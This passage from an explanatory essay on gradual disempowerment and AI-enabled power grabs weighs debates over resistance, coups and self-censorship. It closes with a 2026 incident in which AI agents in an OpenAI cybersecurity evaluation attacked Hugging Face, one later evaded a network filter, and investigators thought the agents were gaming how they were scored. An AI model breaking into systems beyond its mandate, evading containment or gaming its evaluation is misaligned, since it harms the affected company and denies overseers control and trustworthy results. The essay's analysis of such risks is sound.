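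Jedlička is more convincing when he says that they treat conflict only briefly. Their discussion of revolution takes a few sentences and concerns a state whose AI can already predict unrest and shut it down. If automation takes twenty years, soldiers and police will be human for much of that time, and a government that faced a general strike in the fifth year might have to give way. By the eighteenth year the damage would be easier to see, but the government might no longer need the strikers' labor. So resistance is likely to work best early on, when it is hardest to persuade people that they need it.

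People's ability to resist may also decline while they wait. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* cites a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, in which people delegate decisions to AI because it is more efficient, lose the capacity to make those decisions, and find resistance increasingly hard. The post also makes the more basic criticism that Kulveit and colleagues' framework assumes institutions serve people well enough today for corrective feedback to work. If that is wrong, much of what follows from the assumption needs to be reconsidered.

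Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (February 2025) answered one version of the objection about resistance eighteen months before Jedlička's paper. It describes people who say that the state will redistribute wealth if workers lose their income, then that democratic values will protect people if the state stops looking after them, and then that politics or the market will correct the culture. Kulveit finds each answer reasonable alone, but all of them rely on institutions that depend less on people than before. This is a good reply to someone who expects one healthy institution to rescue the others. It is a weaker reply to Jedlička, whose rebels can act without healthy institutions, as the Luddites did when most of them could not vote.

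A commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues to AI. They thought power was more likely to end up with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians than with AI systems. A co-author sympathised with much of this but could still imagine serious disempowerment. The objection about elections is stronger against scenarios in which no person is in control than against capture by a small group, which could feed everyone and still make all the decisions.

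AI might help people organise, for instance if everyone had a loyal AI adviser to warn of trouble and suggest responses. In an exchange under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors replies that even perfectly loyal advisers won't necessarily solve problems of collective action. A shopkeeper's adviser might correctly tell him to replace his staff because the shop across the road is about to do so, and the other shopkeeper's adviser might give the same advice.

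### Abrupt politics without abrupt technology

The "social singularity" in Jedlička's title is a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity, meaning the arrival of AI far beyond human ability. The response has to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so an ordinary protest or a delayed regulation would not qualify. It can come before the technology does and even prevent it from arriving, which would make the prediction self-defeating.

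Suppose AI improves steadily for a decade, with no intelligence explosion. In the seventh year, a widely read forecast convinces people that most jobs will disappear by the tenth. Within months, people riot at data centres, a new party wins an election, and the government nationalises the AI companies. Politics changes suddenly that year, even though AI capabilities improve no faster than before.

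Slow progress in AI does not necessarily mean a slow loss of power. Jedlička thinks an upheaval could halt AI, be directed at the companies and researchers who build it, or be directed at the people trying to restrain it. A failed uprising could also strengthen those already in charge and settle a country's course for decades.

Fear of a power grab could also lead to a coup. 80,000 Hours warns that if everyone believes that everyone else is trying to gain power through AI, some may try to seize it first. A general who has read about secret loyalties might attempt a coup before the company that supplies his drones can, even if the company has no such plan. Kulveit also says in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* that gradual disempowerment raises the risk of coups.

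Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely a social singularity is, and he admits that he has no systematic way to turn his mechanisms into scenarios. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest breaks out with no apparent warning. His idea is therefore hard to test, since even twenty calm years wouldn't refute it. It is more useful for questioning forecasts of smooth change than for predicting what will happen.

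### Why a majority may still fail to act

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Qureshi asked Hadshar why the majority wouldn't simply prevent a handful of people from running everything, since almost nobody wants that. Hadshar gave two main reasons. First, events might move too fast for institutions to respond, which she thinks applies especially to a sudden seizure of power during a very large intelligence explosion. Second, people might be unable to tell what was happening. This could occur with slower change if it was still fast enough to be confusing, the powerful had better AI tools than everyone else, and some of them were deliberately hiding what they did.

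Slow progress gives people more time to respond, but they may still not understand what is happening. Hadshar expects it to be hard to find out who has the best models, who has the most chips and what deals the largest companies are making with each other. She accepts that if people could easily see that they were losing power, and had nothing more pressing to worry about, they would "fight tooth and nail".

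Qureshi found it hard to believe that today's billionaires would let themselves be pushed aside. Hadshar replied that powerful people already neglect dangers to themselves, including the risk that AI could kill everyone. They might also be happy to be bought off. In an automated economy, anyone who owned some capital could become very rich, and the people at the very top could afford to pay potential opponents not to resist. Such payoffs would require rapid economic growth, but not a sudden leap by one company.

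People who understand the problem may also keep quiet about it. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models citizens who want to express dissent but avoid punishment. In the model, more of them censor themselves as surveillance increases or punishments become harsher, and a severe enough policy silences everyone. If AI makes surveillance cheap, it will become harder to tell what people think from an absence of protest.

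When people do speak up, they may only delay a technology. The same paper gives two examples: Green Dam, filtering software that China planned to introduce in 2009, and Microsoft's Recall, which records what a user does on a Windows computer. An early public backlash significantly postponed both, but they later returned in modified forms. That could count as a partial success if the changes removed the worst features. Their return also shows that a government or company can try again after its critics have moved on.

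### How quickly institutions responded in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and coverage by Fortune, Axios, the Press Trust of India and the Associated Press.

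| Date in 2026 | Event or response | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them | 9 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | 38 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | 46 |
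| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a broader pause, after another agent gets past a network filter | 76 |
| 29 September | President Trump and six technology companies sign a White House accord | 80 |

The companies responded within days or weeks, though OpenAI's first measures did not prevent another agent from evading its controls in September. The government took eleven weeks to produce a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, and no court can enforce it. Legislation is slower. New York's RAISE Act, which the state finalised before the attack, takes effect in January 2027, and an audit requirement in Illinois does not start until 2028.

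Whether eleven weeks is slow depends on how fast AI is improving. At the usual pace, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 3 points in that time. At ten times that pace, it would rise by about 33 points, most of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. A one-year takeoff that began on the day of the accord would end before the Illinois duty started, but the duty would be in force for most of a ten-year takeoff.

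These events are weak evidence about power grabs, mainly because nobody was trying to take power. METR thought the agents were mostly trying to work out how the evaluation scored them. The victim had good reason to report the attack, and OpenAI could pause its training without giving up control of its models. A chief executive using those models to gain power would have a strong reason to keep them running. The accord also relies on the goodwill of a president and several company heads, the kind of people a safeguard against power grabs would have to restrain.

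The response to capture would probably take longer than eleven weeks, because there is no single event to respond to. But robots around a parliament would alarm people far more than a break-in at a software company, and judges, generals and crowds might respond the same day.
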